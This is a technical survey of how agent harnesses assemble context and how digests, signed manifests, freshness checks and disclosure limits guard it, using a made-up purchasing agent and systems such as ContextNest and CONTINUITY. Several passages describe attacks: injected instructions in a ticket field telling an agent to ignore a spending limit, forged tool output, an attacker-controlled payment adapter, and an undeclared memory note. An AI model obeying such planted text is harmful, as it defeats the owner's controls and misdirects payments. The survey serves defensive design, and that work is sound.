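# Provenance and minimal disclosure for the context given to AI agents

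## What agents are given as context, and three ways it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop with ordinary software called the harness. The harness sends text to the model, runs the tool calls the model outputs (such as a file read, a database query or a payment) and returns the results, until the model produces a final answer. The model's context is all the text and data it receives in one call. Each item in the context, such as a section of a document, a field of a record or the result of a tool call, has its own source. The model has only its context and its training to draw on, so an agent whose context holds last year's price list will quote last year's prices.

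Provenance and minimal disclosure are requirements on the context given to an agent. Provenance is the record of where an item came from, which version of the source was used, and what happened to the item before it reached the agent. Minimal disclosure means giving a recipient only the information its task needs. Together they require three things that a program can check: each item matches the current version of its source, each item has a declared source, and no item carries more than the task needs. Most systems that enforce these conditions date from 2026, and their designers use several names for the subject, including context governance, context manifests and disclosure minimization.

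*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a procurement agent approves a vendor under a risk threshold that the company had replaced a year earlier. The search index contains both the old policy and the new one, and the search returns the old one, which is relevant to the question. When an auditor objects six months later, nobody can establish which version the agent used, because no log recorded it.

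### How a harness builds the context

The message a user types is a small part of what the model receives. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar lists other parts, including the system prompt, files of project notes, stored memories, and "skills", which are short instruction files for particular tasks. Some requests in Anthropic's own transcripts contained contradictory instructions about code comments from different sources. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined twelve widely used harnesses and found more sources, including directory listings and recent commit messages from the project's version history.

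*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, assembles its context. For the first call to the model, the harness prepares general instructions, tool definitions and a list of input items. The tool definitions come from Codex itself, OpenAI's servers and any external tool servers the user has connected. The input list starts with a message about file permissions and when to ask the user for approval. Optional instructions from the user's configuration and other files follow, then a message with the current directory and the type of command shell, and finally the user's request. OpenAI's server adds a system message and converts everything into one sequence of tokens, the units of text that the model processes.

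If the model responds with a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the whole list again. The old prompt stays unchanged at the front of the new one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. For example, if the working directory changes, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place. A long session therefore accumulates outdated statements alongside current ones. Once the list exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far, a step known as compaction.

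Li and colleagues model each source by its content, role and scope. The role is the text's priority, which is highest for the vendor's system message and lowest for tool output. The scope determines whether the harness reuses the text across all of a user's projects, within one project or within one session. Neither role nor scope identifies which version of the source the harness took the text from.

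### What the model cannot tell from the text

A tool result shows a resource as it was when the agent read it, so it can become outdated while still in the context. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) give the example of an agent that maintains a small web shop. The agent reads a configuration file in which free shipping starts at 100, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, which follows from its context but is now wrong. Liu and colleagues define an observation *o* of a resource *R* as stale at step *j* if *o* is still in the context at step *j* and differs from what a fresh reading of *R* at step *j* would return. An agent therefore can't tell whether an observation is stale by rereading its context. A timestamp helps only a little, because it shows when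 the resource was read but not whether it has changed since. Adding the new value may not fix the problem either. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that even frontier models can answer with an old value when the updated one is also in the context.

The origin of a message is just as hard to determine from the text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three things that people conflate under "provenance". Claimed provenance is an assertion in the text ("the calculator reports..."). Role-based provenance is the position of a message in the conversation format. Authenticated provenance is an origin that someone has established outside the text. The paper argues that if a model's trust in a message depends only on the transcript, and a user imitating a tool could produce the same transcript as the real tool, then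 no rule applied to the transcript can tell them apart. Anyone able to write that transcript therefore receives the trust meant for the tool. The solution is a code computed with a secret key that the imitator lacks, which a program must verify outside the transcript.

Models do not reliably follow role labels, even though the harness sets them, so an outsider cannot easily forge them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of a text from how it sounds, and that this inference overrides the label when the two conflict.

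Having the model inspect its own evidence is also unsafe. On propositional logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to judge it, but adopted the same answer in 93 to 100% of cases when it was presented as outside evidence. Most designs in this field instead use a checker, which is ordinary code that accepts or rejects a context by fixed rules.

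### Digests, signatures and manifests

The checker's basic tool is the digest, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from any content. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is one word or a whole archive. The same bytes always give the same digest, and any change to them almost certainly gives a different one. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that produces a given digest, or two messages that produce the same digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012) describes using digests to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. A harness can record a policy's digest when it reads the policy, then later compute the live policy's digest and compare the two.

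A digest is computed from a record's bytes, and the same record can be written as bytes in many ways. The lines `{"limit":5000,"currency":"EUR"}` and `{"currency": "EUR", "limit": 5000}` contain the same facts, but they have different digests because their spacing and order differ. A checker comparing such digests would raise a false alarm each time a database returned its fields in a new order. To prevent this, both sides convert each record to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before they hash it. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a canonical form for JSON, the data format used in the example.

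Even accented letters need a rule, since Unicode allows "é" as one character or as "e" plus a separate accent. The encoder in *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts* (2026) accepts only one normalized form of each string and rejects the others instead of silently repairing them. A repaired string would no longer be the one the sender supplied. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for how agents should release sets of related files, requires each manifest to specify its canonical form and digest algorithm, since anyone repeating the computation needs both.

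A digest identifies content but not its author. Anyone who can edit a file can also compute a new digest for it, and *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts* warns readers not to mistake its locally computed hashes for signatures by the publishers of its sources. A digital signature links content to the holder of a private key. The signer computes the signature with that key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

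Zheng and Yang (2026), describing *CONTINUITY*, their own company's agent-security system, emphasize that even a valid signature establishes little. In their example, a gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to `alias:merchant:9`, but an attacker controls the adapter, the component that translates the alias into a bank account. The adapter outputs the attacker's account and signs the result. The signature is genuine because the adapter did produce that output, and a list of allowed tools does not stop the operation because it is still an ordinary payment. Nothing checks that the account receiving the money matches the approved alias. Zheng and Yang therefore require a separate statement, signed by a trusted directory, that links the alias to the account.

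A manifest lists every item in the context with its source, version and digest, and a signature over the manifest protects the whole list. When an entry is missing or a source does not respond, a checker can fail closed, meaning it rejects or stops, or fail open, meaning it continues anyway. Zheng and Yang choose to fail closed, under a rule that missing evidence leads to rejection or referral to a person, never to an assumption that permission exists.

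### A purchasing agent and its three faults

A made-up case puts the pieces to work. A company's purchasing agent must decide on an order of 4,800 euros. It may place an order by itself if the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit in the spending policy; otherwise a manager decides. The harness collects three items and writes this manifest, with the digests shortened:

| Source | Version | Digest of the source | Permitted form of disclosure |
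|---|---|---|---|
| Spending policy, section 4 | 7 | `8c1f…a2` | Full text of the section |
| Supplier record 2217 | 31 | `40be…97` | Yes-or-no answer: approved? |
| Ticket 881 | 2 | `d95a…0c` | Extract: goods, amount, reason |

The model receives the policy section with its limit of 5,000 euros, the words "approved: yes", and three fields of the ticket. The amount is under the limit, and the agent places the order. The words "approved: yes" have a different digest from the supplier record they were derived from, so when a harness passes on reduced fields, a real checker needs a second digest for the reduced text and a record of the step that produced it.

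Suppose the finance department lowers the limit to 3,000 euros after the harness has recorded the digest. The context still contains 5,000, so the agent would place an order that needs a manager's approval. The checker fetches section 4 again, converts it to canonical form and computes a digest that differs from `8c1f…a2`. It reports a stale digest: policy recorded at version 7, now at version 8. The report does not show that the limit fell, because a corrected comma would also produce a mismatch. The harness must then reload the section, after which the model receives the new limit and refers the order to the manager. Because the result holds only for the moment of the check, Zheng and Yang's system compares the digest of the governing security policy again immediately before an action takes effect. Some designs also link successive versions of a document in a chain, so that a later edit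 to the history breaks the links.

In another faulty version, the prompt contains a fourth piece of text: "Finance has cleared this supplier for orders up to 10,000 euros." It comes from an undeclared source, a memory file left by an earlier session, and has no entry in the manifest. The three listed entries are correct, so a checker that examines only the manifest accepts the context. To find the note, the checker has to match every part of the actual prompt to an entry and reject any text that has none. Zheng and Yang's prototype verifies a signed manifest but relies on the surrounding software to ensure that the manifest covers the bytes shown to the model. The note may be true, but nobody can find out who cleared the supplier or whether the clearance still stands.

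The remaining fault is a raw context leak. The harness passes the agent the entire supplier record, including the address, contact persons and bank details, when "approved: yes" was enough. The record is current and the manifest lists it, so the digest check and the source check both succeed. The checker detects the leak only by comparing the context with the last column of the manifest, and reports a full record where only a yes-or-no answer is permitted. The agent can still place the same order as it would without the extra data, so a company that tests only whether its agents decide correctly could miss the leak for years.

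Several faults can occur together, so Zheng and Yang's verifier collects all the reasons for a rejection instead of stopping at the first. *Beyond Object Validation* requires the same wherever the remaining checks still make sense, and it does not allow partial releases. This strictness also delays harmless work. If the supplier database is down for an hour, a checker that fails closed holds up every order, including the correct ones.

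### Two boundaries of disclosure

So far, only the model has received the bank details in the leaked record. Disclosure happens at two boundaries. When the harness copies text from a source into the context, it discloses the text to the model. When the agent calls a tool, hands a subtask to another agent or sends a message, it discloses information to whoever operates that tool, agent or mailbox. Disclosing the same information can be proper at one boundary and improper at the other. For example, an agent that pays invoices may need a supplier's account number in its context and may send it to the bank, but the freight company it asks for a delivery quote has no use for the number.

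Information placed in an agent's context often leaves the company as well. Codex sends its context over the network to a model service, normally OpenAI's. Bolin explains that Codex keeps each request self-contained so that the service need not store the conversation. The harness therefore resends the accumulated history with every call. If a supplier record is included by mistake in the third call, it is sent again with every later call until compaction replaces it or the session ends.

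It is harder to control what leaves the context, because data can leave by many routes. Zheng and Yang point out that email, web requests, a browser, a command shell and a remote agent can all carry the same data to the same outsider. A rule on the email tool leaves the other routes open, so they call for control over every route that has the same effect. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, an architecture proposal without experiments, describe a longer path in which one organization's service interprets a person's request, a second organization's agent takes over, a model in a third region does the reasoning, and a company's interface completes the job. Each transition can change which data is exposed to whom. If the purchasing agent delegates the supplier check along such a path, the restriction to a yes-or-no answer applies to the next party only if someone passes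 it along with the record.

Keeping data out of the context is the stronger control, because a model cannot repeat what it never received. However, a tool with its own access to the supplier database can still disclose the record, even if the record was never in the model's context.

### Integrity and truth

All these checks concern integrity, which is whether the text in the context matches its declared source. The source itself may be wrong. If a clerk ticked "approved" for the wrong supplier, the record has a valid digest, the manifest lists it, and the model receives "approved: yes" in exactly the permitted form. *Beyond the Document* (2026), which proposes signed packages of documents for agents to consult, reports that the hashes in its four test packages matched on recomputation. It takes this to show that the bytes agree with the manifest, but not that the approvals are genuine or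 the facts accurate. The designers of two other systems concede similar limits. Sulpovar and colleagues exclude from their guarantees the case of a human reviewer who approves misinformation, and Zheng and Yang do not attempt to prove that a trusted source returned true information.

Hostile text can pass in the same way. Anyone who may open a ticket can write a sentence in its "reason" field telling the agent to disregard the spending limit. The ticket is current, the manifest declares it, and the permitted extract includes the field. Li and colleagues treat web pages, downloaded documents and issue reports as ordinary routes for such text, and an agent has to read all of them to do its job. The manifest at least lets the company find out afterwards which version of which ticket carried the sentence. Limiting the permitted form to a number or a yes-or-no answer can do more, because it leaves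 no room for an instruction, but it also removes whatever the requester had to explain.

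## Designs that tie each item to the current version of its source

To find out whether an item is out of date, a checker reads the source again and compares digests. Let *S(t)* be the content of the source at time *t*, *c* the conversion to canonical form, and *H* the hash function. When the harness reads the source at time *t₀*, it records *d* = *H(c(S(t₀)))*. At a later time *t*, the item is fresh if

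*H(c(S(t)))* = *d*

and a mismatch means that the digest is stale. Digests and version numbers behave slightly differently here. If someone lowers the spending limit from 5,000 to 3,000 and then restores it, the version number has gone up by two, but the digest is the same as before and the old context is correct again.

Computing the hash takes almost no time, so nearly all the time goes to rereading the source. Rereading a row in a local database is fast. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.10 milliseconds for a database write that first compared version numbers. Checking a web page takes much longer. A web server can attach a version tag, called an ETag, to a page, and a client can later request the page only if the tag has changed. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad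 and Yoon, 2026) reports that such requests took 565 milliseconds on average and that only 11.3% of servers ever answered "not modified". Without that answer, the client receives the whole page again and has to compare the content itself.

### When to check

A harness can run the check when it assembles the context, before each model call, or just before an action. Checking at assembly adds little work, because the harness is already reading the sources, and it catches old copies in a search index or cache. But it misses later changes, and an agent's session may last for hours.

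Concord, Liu and colleagues' system, repairs outdated context before the model call. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the source's version, and which part the agent read. For files, the version is the SHA-256 digest of the content. When an edit changes that digest, Concord finds and repairs every tool result that depends on the file. Depending on the settings, it replaces the old text with the new, adds a warning, removes the text from later prompts, or makes the agent read the file again. The prototype detects only edits made through one particular editing tool, so it misses changes that a colleague makes in another program. It also doesn't repair summaries or plans that the model has already written from the old text, which is a serious gap in long sessions, where compaction turns old tool results into summaries.

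A source can change in the delay between an agent's check and its action, a problem security researchers call "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it as an agent reading or validating a state in one step, then acting on it in a later step on the assumption that nothing has changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains why the delay is hard to avoid for agents that operate a web browser. After capturing the page, the model needs time to interpret it and choose an action, and the page can change during that time. Checking again immediately before the click shortens the delay but can't remove it, because web pages offer no way to check and act in a single step.

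In a database, a command of the form `UPDATE … WHERE version = 17` changes a row only if the row is still at version 17. The harness must take the version number from its own record of what it read. When Zheng and colleagues let models supply the number, some wrote a different one from the one they had seen. If that number matched the row's new version, the check passed and an unsafe write went through.

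### Expiry times

An expiry time can replace these designs and needs no contact with the source, but someone has to guess how long the content will stay valid. The web standard *HTTP Caching* (2022) calls a stored response "fresh" as long as a cache may reuse it without checking with the original server, and calls that check "validation". A page can therefore be fresh under the standard and stale by the formula above.

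The right expiry time varies widely with the kind of content. Mansoor and colleagues downloaded the same pages repeatedly over a week and fitted a half-life to each kind of content, the time after which half the pages have changed. The half-life was 16 days for pages on corporate and policy facts and 15 hours for pages on finance and news. In their model, the probability that a page has changed is 1 − 2^(−*a*/*h*), where *a* is its age and *h* the half-life. After one day, that probability is about 4% for a policy page and 67% for a news page. A one-day expiry for both would discard policy pages that were nearly all unchanged, and by the end of the day about two thirds of the news pages still being served would have changed.

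Some designs combine the two methods. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a frozen snapshot for each decision. The snapshot fixes the revisions of the data, rules and policies involved, lists the conditions that would make it invalid, and has a lease, which is a time limit on its use. If a job finishes after the lease expires, the system must check the result against the current context before accepting it. Other agents that use the result must also recheck it, even if the message announcing a change arrives late.

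### ContextNest

ContextNest, which Sulpovar and colleagues published in June 2026, applies version control to a whole collection of documents, called a vault. PromptOwl, the first author's company, develops the software. The design starts from six properties that a governed collection must have:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Every version carries its author and its creation and editing times, and search results include them |
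| Version identity | The versions of a document form one numbered sequence, and each log entry identifies exactly one version |
| Integrity | A program can detect any change to a published version, its authorship data or its place in the sequence |
| Deterministic selection | The same query at the same checkpoint always returns the same versions |
| Traceability | For each output, the log lists exactly the versions that informed it |
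| Temporal consistency | Anyone can rebuild, bit for bit, the set of versions that was current at an earlier checkpoint |

The software cannot meet the traceability requirement alone, because its log covers what an agent reads from the vault but omits text that reaches the model by other routes. None of the six properties requires an agent to receive the newest version, but ContextNest achieves this through its rules on publication and addresses.

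Every document is either a draft or published, and ordinary queries return only published documents. In "governed" mode, a new document starts as a draft, and a reviewer other than its author must approve it. The default "ungoverned" mode publishes each new document as soon as someone saves it, without review.

Each published version extends a chain of hashes:

```
chain[n] = SHA-256( chain[n-1] : content_hash[n] : version[n]
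                    : edited_by[n] : edited_at[n] )
```

The colons are separators. For the first version, a fixed string replaces `chain[n-1]`. The content hash is the digest of the stored text. By default, ContextNest stores the first version and every tenth one in full. For the others, it stores and hashes only the differences from the previous version.

Suppose the spending policy has seven versions and someone secretly edits version 5, or changes its date so that it seems to predate a review. `chain[5]` no longer matches. Because `chain[6]` depends on `chain[5]`, and `chain[7]` on `chain[6]`, they fail too, and a verifier can see that the mismatches start at version 5.

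A chain covers one document, but documents refer to each other. When someone republishes a glossary, every policy that cites it immediately points to the new definitions, whether or not they still suit the policy. ContextNest therefore creates a checkpoint at each publication. The checkpoint lists the current version number and chain hash of every published document, and another hash links it to the previous checkpoint. To rebuild the vault at checkpoint 12, the software loads that checkpoint's list, reconstructs each version and compares its chain hash with the listed one.

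A floating address in ContextNest, such as `contextnest://policies/spending`, returns the latest published version, which suits daily work. For audits, a pinned address such as `contextnest://policies/spending@12` returns the version that was current at checkpoint 12. If someone leaves a pinned address in an agent's standing instructions, it will keep supplying an old policy, and the hash will still be valid. A floating address guarantees the latest version only at the moment of the request, because ContextNest, unlike Concord, doesn't revisit text that is already in a context.

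Some information, such as the open tickets in a support system, lives outside the vault and changes constantly. ContextNest handles it with source nodes, which are documents containing instructions for fetching the data. The agent makes the calls, and the log keeps only a digest of the result. A digest can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can recover lost content from it. An optional "staged" state saves the result itself, with its own hash chain, and hides it from other sessions until a steward, a person responsible for the documents, promotes it to a document. By default, the software deletes staged content after 30 days unless a steward has promoted or pinned it, and keeps only its hash. Sulpovar and colleagues present staging as a way for an auditor to recover the evidence six months later, but under the default setting this works only for content that a steward has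 promoted or pinned.

The threat model covers four adversaries. One edits published content, another rewrites authors, dates or version order, and a third forges checkpoints. The fourth can't modify the vault but causes an agent to receive an old version, for example through a misconfigured cache. Pinned addresses and the default to the latest version help against this adversary, but where they fail, the log only shows afterwards which version the agent used. The threat model does not cover secrecy, attacks on availability, or agents that impersonate other agents.

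Sulpovar and colleagues concede that the chain detects tampering but doesn't prevent it, since a person with write access can change both the content and the hashes. But such a person can also avoid detection. The hashes involve no secret key, so an attacker who edits version 5 can recompute every later hash and the checkpoints, leaving a history that passes verification. To expose the change, the company would need a copy of some later hash in a place the attacker can't write to. The first experiments compared ContextNest with keyword search, with mixed results, and did not test tampering. A planned test includes six attacks, and its designers predict certain detection of all but one, a coordinated edit that keeps two related histories consistent.

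### Answers that join several stores

Programming agents often use a service that answers questions about a code base, such as what a function does and which other functions call it. The service takes the function's text from the files and the list of callers from a graph that it computed earlier. After an edit, the graph may take another second to update. During that second, checking each item separately would find nothing wrong, because the text matches the file and the list of callers matches the stored graph, even though the two describe different versions of the program.

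*Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) illustrates this with a renamed function. At first `codetripLiveCaller` calls `codetripLiveTarget`. An edit renames the second function to `codetripLiveTargetRenamed` and updates the caller to match. In the faulty response, the caller's text contains the new name, but the graph still shows it calling the old one, so the response as a whole matches no revision of the code. An agent might conclude that the call is broken and try to fix it.

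Shi's remedy is a contract for such services, which he implemented in his own open-source tool, Codetrip. For a response *a*, let facts(*a*) be the facts it contains and rev(*f*) the revision from which the service derived fact *f*. Then

revisions(*a*) = { rev(*f*) | *f* in facts(*a*) }

and the contract requires |revisions(*a*)| = 1. The single revision must also be complete, meaning that every store the query needs has finished processing it. While an update is under way, the service may wait, report that it is unavailable, or answer entirely from the old revision. Once the new revision is ready, it must answer entirely from that.

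A warning that the graph is still updating doesn't satisfy the contract, because the agent learns that something may be old but can't work out from the text which facts belong together. A complete but old answer is easier to handle because it is coherent and the harness can query again later.

Codetrip enforces the contract by controlling when a new revision becomes visible. It saves the whole change to a journal on disk, updates the stores one after another, and then advances the graph's revision number, which serves as the reference for all the others. A lock blocks queries during these steps. If the process crashes halfway, Codetrip completes the journaled change on restart before accepting queries. The contract specifies only what a query may return, so other services could use database transactions or immutable snapshots instead.

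When Shi let Codetrip combine live files with an older graph, 150 updates produced only one mixed answer and one otherwise invalid response, even though the test timed its queries to catch mixed answers. The stronger reason for the contract is that ordinary testing would miss mixed answers, because all 150 updates ended in a correct final state.

A complete but old answer satisfies the contract, so an agent that needs current facts still needs a freshness check. The contract also applies to each response separately. If an agent asks about one function before an edit and another afterwards, its context will contain answers from different revisions, even though each answer is internally consistent. ContextNest's pinned addresses can prevent this if every address in a task uses the same checkpoint, but the agent then won't see later corrections.

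### Fingerprints for code and lockfiles for instructions

Two lighter designs for programming agents protect only selected items in the context. In *Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026), developers attach structured notes to important functions, such as a pricing function that gives VIP customers 10% off orders above 100. The notes describe the business rule, list related interfaces and data fields, state a contract (here, the customer is a VIP, the order exceeds 100, and the resulting rate is 0.9), and name a test that provides evidence for the rule.

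Gao's tool computes four digests for each such unit, one each for its code, description, contract and evidence. The unit is fresh if all four match the values from its last validation, and valid if it is fresh and its tests pass. If a digest differs, the tool reports a specific reason, such as "source changed since validation" or "contract changed since validation".

Gao tried the tool on 50 deliberate changes and 17 unrelated edits elsewhere in the same files, and it classified all 67 correctly. An ordinary file of written rules, generated from the same notes, revealed none of the 50 changes because it has nothing to compare the code against. The edits were artificial and involved 17 functions in three small Python libraries, so the results show that the mechanism works but give little evidence about daily use. The code digest covers only the function's own lines. If someone changes a helper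 function that the pricing rule calls, the unit still counts as fresh, and only running the test again could reveal the problem.

Software projects use lockfiles to record the exact version and digest of every package they install. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) applies the idea to agent instructions (agent definitions and rule files), which developers tend to copy from project to project. In a sample of public repositories, 10.1% of configuration files were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories, but about four fifths of the sampled files were build workflows, not agent instructions.

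Madatha's tool, Rel(AI)Build, keeps a registry with a SHA-256 digest for each definition. At installation it recomputes the digest of the downloaded file and aborts if it doesn't match the registry's. The project's lockfile then records what the tool installed and where it came from, along with a code computed from the lockfile's content and a key. By default the tool derives this key from the lockfile's location on the machine, so any program running under the same user account can forge the code. Madatha therefore claims only that the code detects accidental changes, such as a botched merge, and leaves stronger signatures for later.

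Madatha describes the tool's audit log as hash-chained, but the published verification routine recomputes each line's hash from that line alone. Someone could delete a whole line and every remaining line would still verify. ContextNest includes the previous hash in each new hash to guard against this.

A lockfile establishes that the installed instructions are the ones the team chose but, unlike a freshness check, doesn't establish that they are current. If the registry later publishes a correction, the old file still matches its recorded digest, and the agent keeps following it until someone updates the lockfile. This may be right for instructions, since few teams would want their agents' rules to change without review, but it would be a poor way to handle prices or spending limits.

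### Harmless edits

The obvious objection to all these designs is that a digest changes whether an edit corrects a comma or lowers a spending limit. Mansoor and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by removing menus and other boilerplate from web pages before hashing them. They then had a small language model judge 396 of the remaining changes, and it found that only 34.3% affected the answer to the question at hand. The figure is rough because the model was small, but it suggests that most alarms on web pages are needless. A false alarm does little harm if the harness only reloads a page, but it does more if a system that fails closed blocks an action. In database tests by Zheng and colleagues, version checks blocked actions after most harmless changes.

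When an edit is small, Concord replaces the old text with the new, so it doesn't need to determine whether the change mattered. It also ignores edits outside the lines that the agent read. Gao's tool similarly hashes single functions, after an earlier version that hashed whole files raised false alarms over unrelated edits.

A digest can cover as little as a single value. In CONTINUITY, the security system of Zheng and Yang, each value in a proposed action has a record of its path, source and digest. The verifier looks up the value at that path, for example the amount of a payment, and recomputes the digest. CONTINUITY uses these records to establish where a value came from, but a freshness check could also use digests of single values. The purchasing agent's harness could hash only the number 5,000 from the spending policy, so that correcting commas in the surrounding text would not change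 the digest. However, the meaning of a number often depends on text elsewhere. If the finance department adds a sentence to section 1 saying that all limits now include sales tax, the number in section 4 and its digest stay the same, and the check misses the change.

Measuring how much a text has changed is less promising. Besides exact digests, Rel(AI)Build computes a similarity score for agent instructions, which is the share of all distinct words in the old and new versions that appear in both. It rates the risk as low when the score is 0.80 or higher. Madatha calculates that adding one new word to an instruction with 100 distinct words gives a score of 0.99. Rel(AI)Build would therefore rate the change as low risk even if that word were `--no-verify`, an option that switches off checks.

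An older approach, used on the web, lets the source decide which versions count as the same. *HTTP Conditional Requests*, from http.dev, explains that a normal ETag means two copies are identical byte for byte, while a "weak" one means only that they are equivalent in meaning. *Semantic Validators for HTTP* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes another tag for cases where several pages or formats present the same underlying record. The server would define which states of the record count as equivalent, and a client could make an update conditional on that state. This approach works only as well as the server's definition, and the operator of a supplier database can't know which details matter to each agent that reads it.

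The most precise alternative to comparing versions is to test the conditions that make the action acceptable. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to promote a data snapshot to production. The agent saw the snapshot at version 17, with its validation passed. If an audit process then updates a counter, the snapshot moves to version 18 and a version check blocks the promotion unnecessarily. The promotion would go through under a rule that requires only that validation has passed, policy allows the promotion, the data is intact and nobody has promoted the snapshot yet. If validation fails in the meantime, both the version check and the rule block the promotion. For the purchasing agent, the rule would be that the supplier is approved and the amount is within the current limit. An order of 4,800 euros would still be allowed after a comma was corrected in the source, but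 not after the limit dropped to 3,000 euros.

Such a rule covers only the conditions that someone wrote down, and in the same experiments it missed all five hazards outside those conditions. It also needs structured fields to test, so a program cannot apply it to a policy written as a page of prose with exceptions. In that case, the harness can only reload the page and have the model read it again.

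## Designs that require a declared source for everything the model sees

A freshness check examines only the items listed in the manifest, so it misses any text in the prompt that the manifest omits. This is why the checker missed the purchasing agent's memory note, which cleared a supplier for orders up to 10,000 euros. To catch such a note, a checker has to confirm both that every item in the manifest appears in the prompt and that all the text in the prompt is listed in the manifest.

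Let the context be a string *x* of *n* bytes. Each manifest entry *i* names a source and records the start *aᵢ*, the end *bᵢ* and the digest *dᵢ* of the text taken from it. The manifest is accurate if

*H(x[aᵢ : bᵢ])* = *dᵢ* for every entry *i*

and it has full coverage if each of the *n* bytes lies inside the range of some entry. Provenance is complete when the manifest has both properties. Headings, separators and other text that the harness adds count too, so they need an entry naming the template they came from.

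A program can easily check each entry's accuracy separately, because it needs only the entry's text and source. *MemStrata* (2026), a system that gathers evidence from past conversations to answer questions, stores each excerpt with its session, turn, byte position and a hash of the turn. It then verifies that the excerpt exactly matches that part of the source. If metadata is missing, it records the gap instead of inventing a value.

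Coverage is harder because the checker needs the finished prompt, and the code that assembles the prompt may draw on places nobody has listed. Li and colleagues looked for these places by having a language model read each harness's source code and trace every path by which text could enter. One source can have several paths. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads memory files from both the user's home directory and the current project. Even the harness may not have the final text. A manifest written by Codex, for example, could not cover the system message that OpenAI's server adds.

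When someone requests selected objects from a manifest, the system in *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts* also discloses every evidence record they depend on, directly or indirectly, and every source behind those records. It finds these by following dependency lists approved by a trusted reviewer, so the disclosure is complete only with respect to those lists. If the reviewer overlooked a dependency, the disclosure omits it even though all the hashes match.

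### The two manifests in CONTINUITY

CONTINUITY, which Zheng and Yang published in September 2026, traces individual values in a proposed action back to their sources. It assumes that an attacker may control everything the model proposes, so a verifier must accept the evidence for a payment or other outside effect before it can happen. The verifier ignores the model's explanations.

The evidence starts with a provenance manifest, which contains source records and claims. A source record gives an identifier, a class and a digest. The classes "external", "tool result" and "memory" mark a source as untrusted. A claim has the form

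(*f*, *id*, *h*ᵥ)

where *f* is the path of one value in the action, *id* identifies the source, and *h*ᵥ is the digest of the value. The path for an amount might be `/action/parameters/amount_cents`. Because each claim covers a single value, changing the amount breaks the amount's claim without affecting the claim for the recipient.

A separate context manifest lists the items supplied to the model and the class of each source. Authorized issuers sign both manifests. Another signed document, the root grant, specifies the task's user and agent, the tools the agent may use, and the limits on particular fields. It also contains the digests of the two manifests, so nobody can swap in a different manifest after the grant is issued.

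The verifier then works through the evidence:

1. It recomputes the digests of both manifests and compares them with the digests in the root grant.
2. It verifies each signature and checks that the signer may sign that kind of document. A component's key cannot sign a root grant, for example.
3. It looks up the value at each claimed path and compares its digest with the claim.
4. For each protected value from an untrusted source, it requires a typed release, a signed permission for that value to fill one named field.

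The typed release exists because useful work often depends on untrusted data. An agent that pays invoices must take the amount from a document that an outsider wrote. A rule against all outside influence would be safe, but it would stop the agent from paying invoices.

### One invoice amount

In Zheng and Yang's finance example, the root grant permits amounts from 1 to 1,000,000 cents. The typed release for an amount from an outside source has a tighter limit of 20,000 cents, or 200 in whole currency units. Suppose an invoice for 148.50 arrives. A trusted validator extracts the amount, 14,850 cents, and signs a release for it. Five payment proposals would then fare as follows:

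| Proposed amount in cents | Release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14,850 | Valid, for 14,850 | This check passes |
| 19,900 | Valid, for 14,850 | Rejected: below the limit, but the digest differs |
| 25,000 | Signed for 25,000, with the limit of 20,000 | Rejected: within the root grant but over the release's limit |
| 14,850 | Expired | Rejected |
| 14,850 | None | Referred for validation or approval |

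The release needs a digest as well as a limit, as the 19,900 case shows. With only a limit, an attacker could raise the amount by a third and stay within the permitted range. The release also names the source document, the destination field, the user, the task, the operation and the tool. Without these, someone could attribute the same number to a different invoice or reuse the release for another payment.

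If a release is missing, the verifier can request a signed validation of the source or a person's approval of the exact action, since an invoice without a release may still be genuine. It rejects the action outright if a signature is invalid or the evidence has expired.

All of this depends on the validator reading the invoice correctly, which Zheng and Yang acknowledge their system does not prove. If the validator signs the subtotal instead of the total, the digest still matches and the amount is still under the limit, but the company pays too little. An attacker could cause such an error with an oddly formatted invoice, without attacking the cryptography.

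A matching digest also does not show why the model chose an action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a similar system, CXI, which also ties each release to one field. A file path taken from an error log may fill the file path field but not the field that records approval. However, CXI tracks influence as well as the origin of the bytes. For example, if hostile text led the model to select the tool `repo.write_file`, CXI treats the tool name as derived from that text, even if the name came from a trusted registry.

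The same thing can happen with invoices if an email persuades the model to pay one of two genuine invoices a month early. The amount and the recipient both have correct sources, and neither claim mentions the email. CXI requires separate authority for the call itself, covering whether it should happen, when, and whether the agent may repeat it. For each protected field, the system must also keep a conservative set of everything that may have influenced it, and it rejects the action if that record is unknown, stale or ambiguous. When a language model fills in the field, anything in the prompt may have influenced it, so the set can be no more complete than the manifest of the prompt.

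### Values that change on the way

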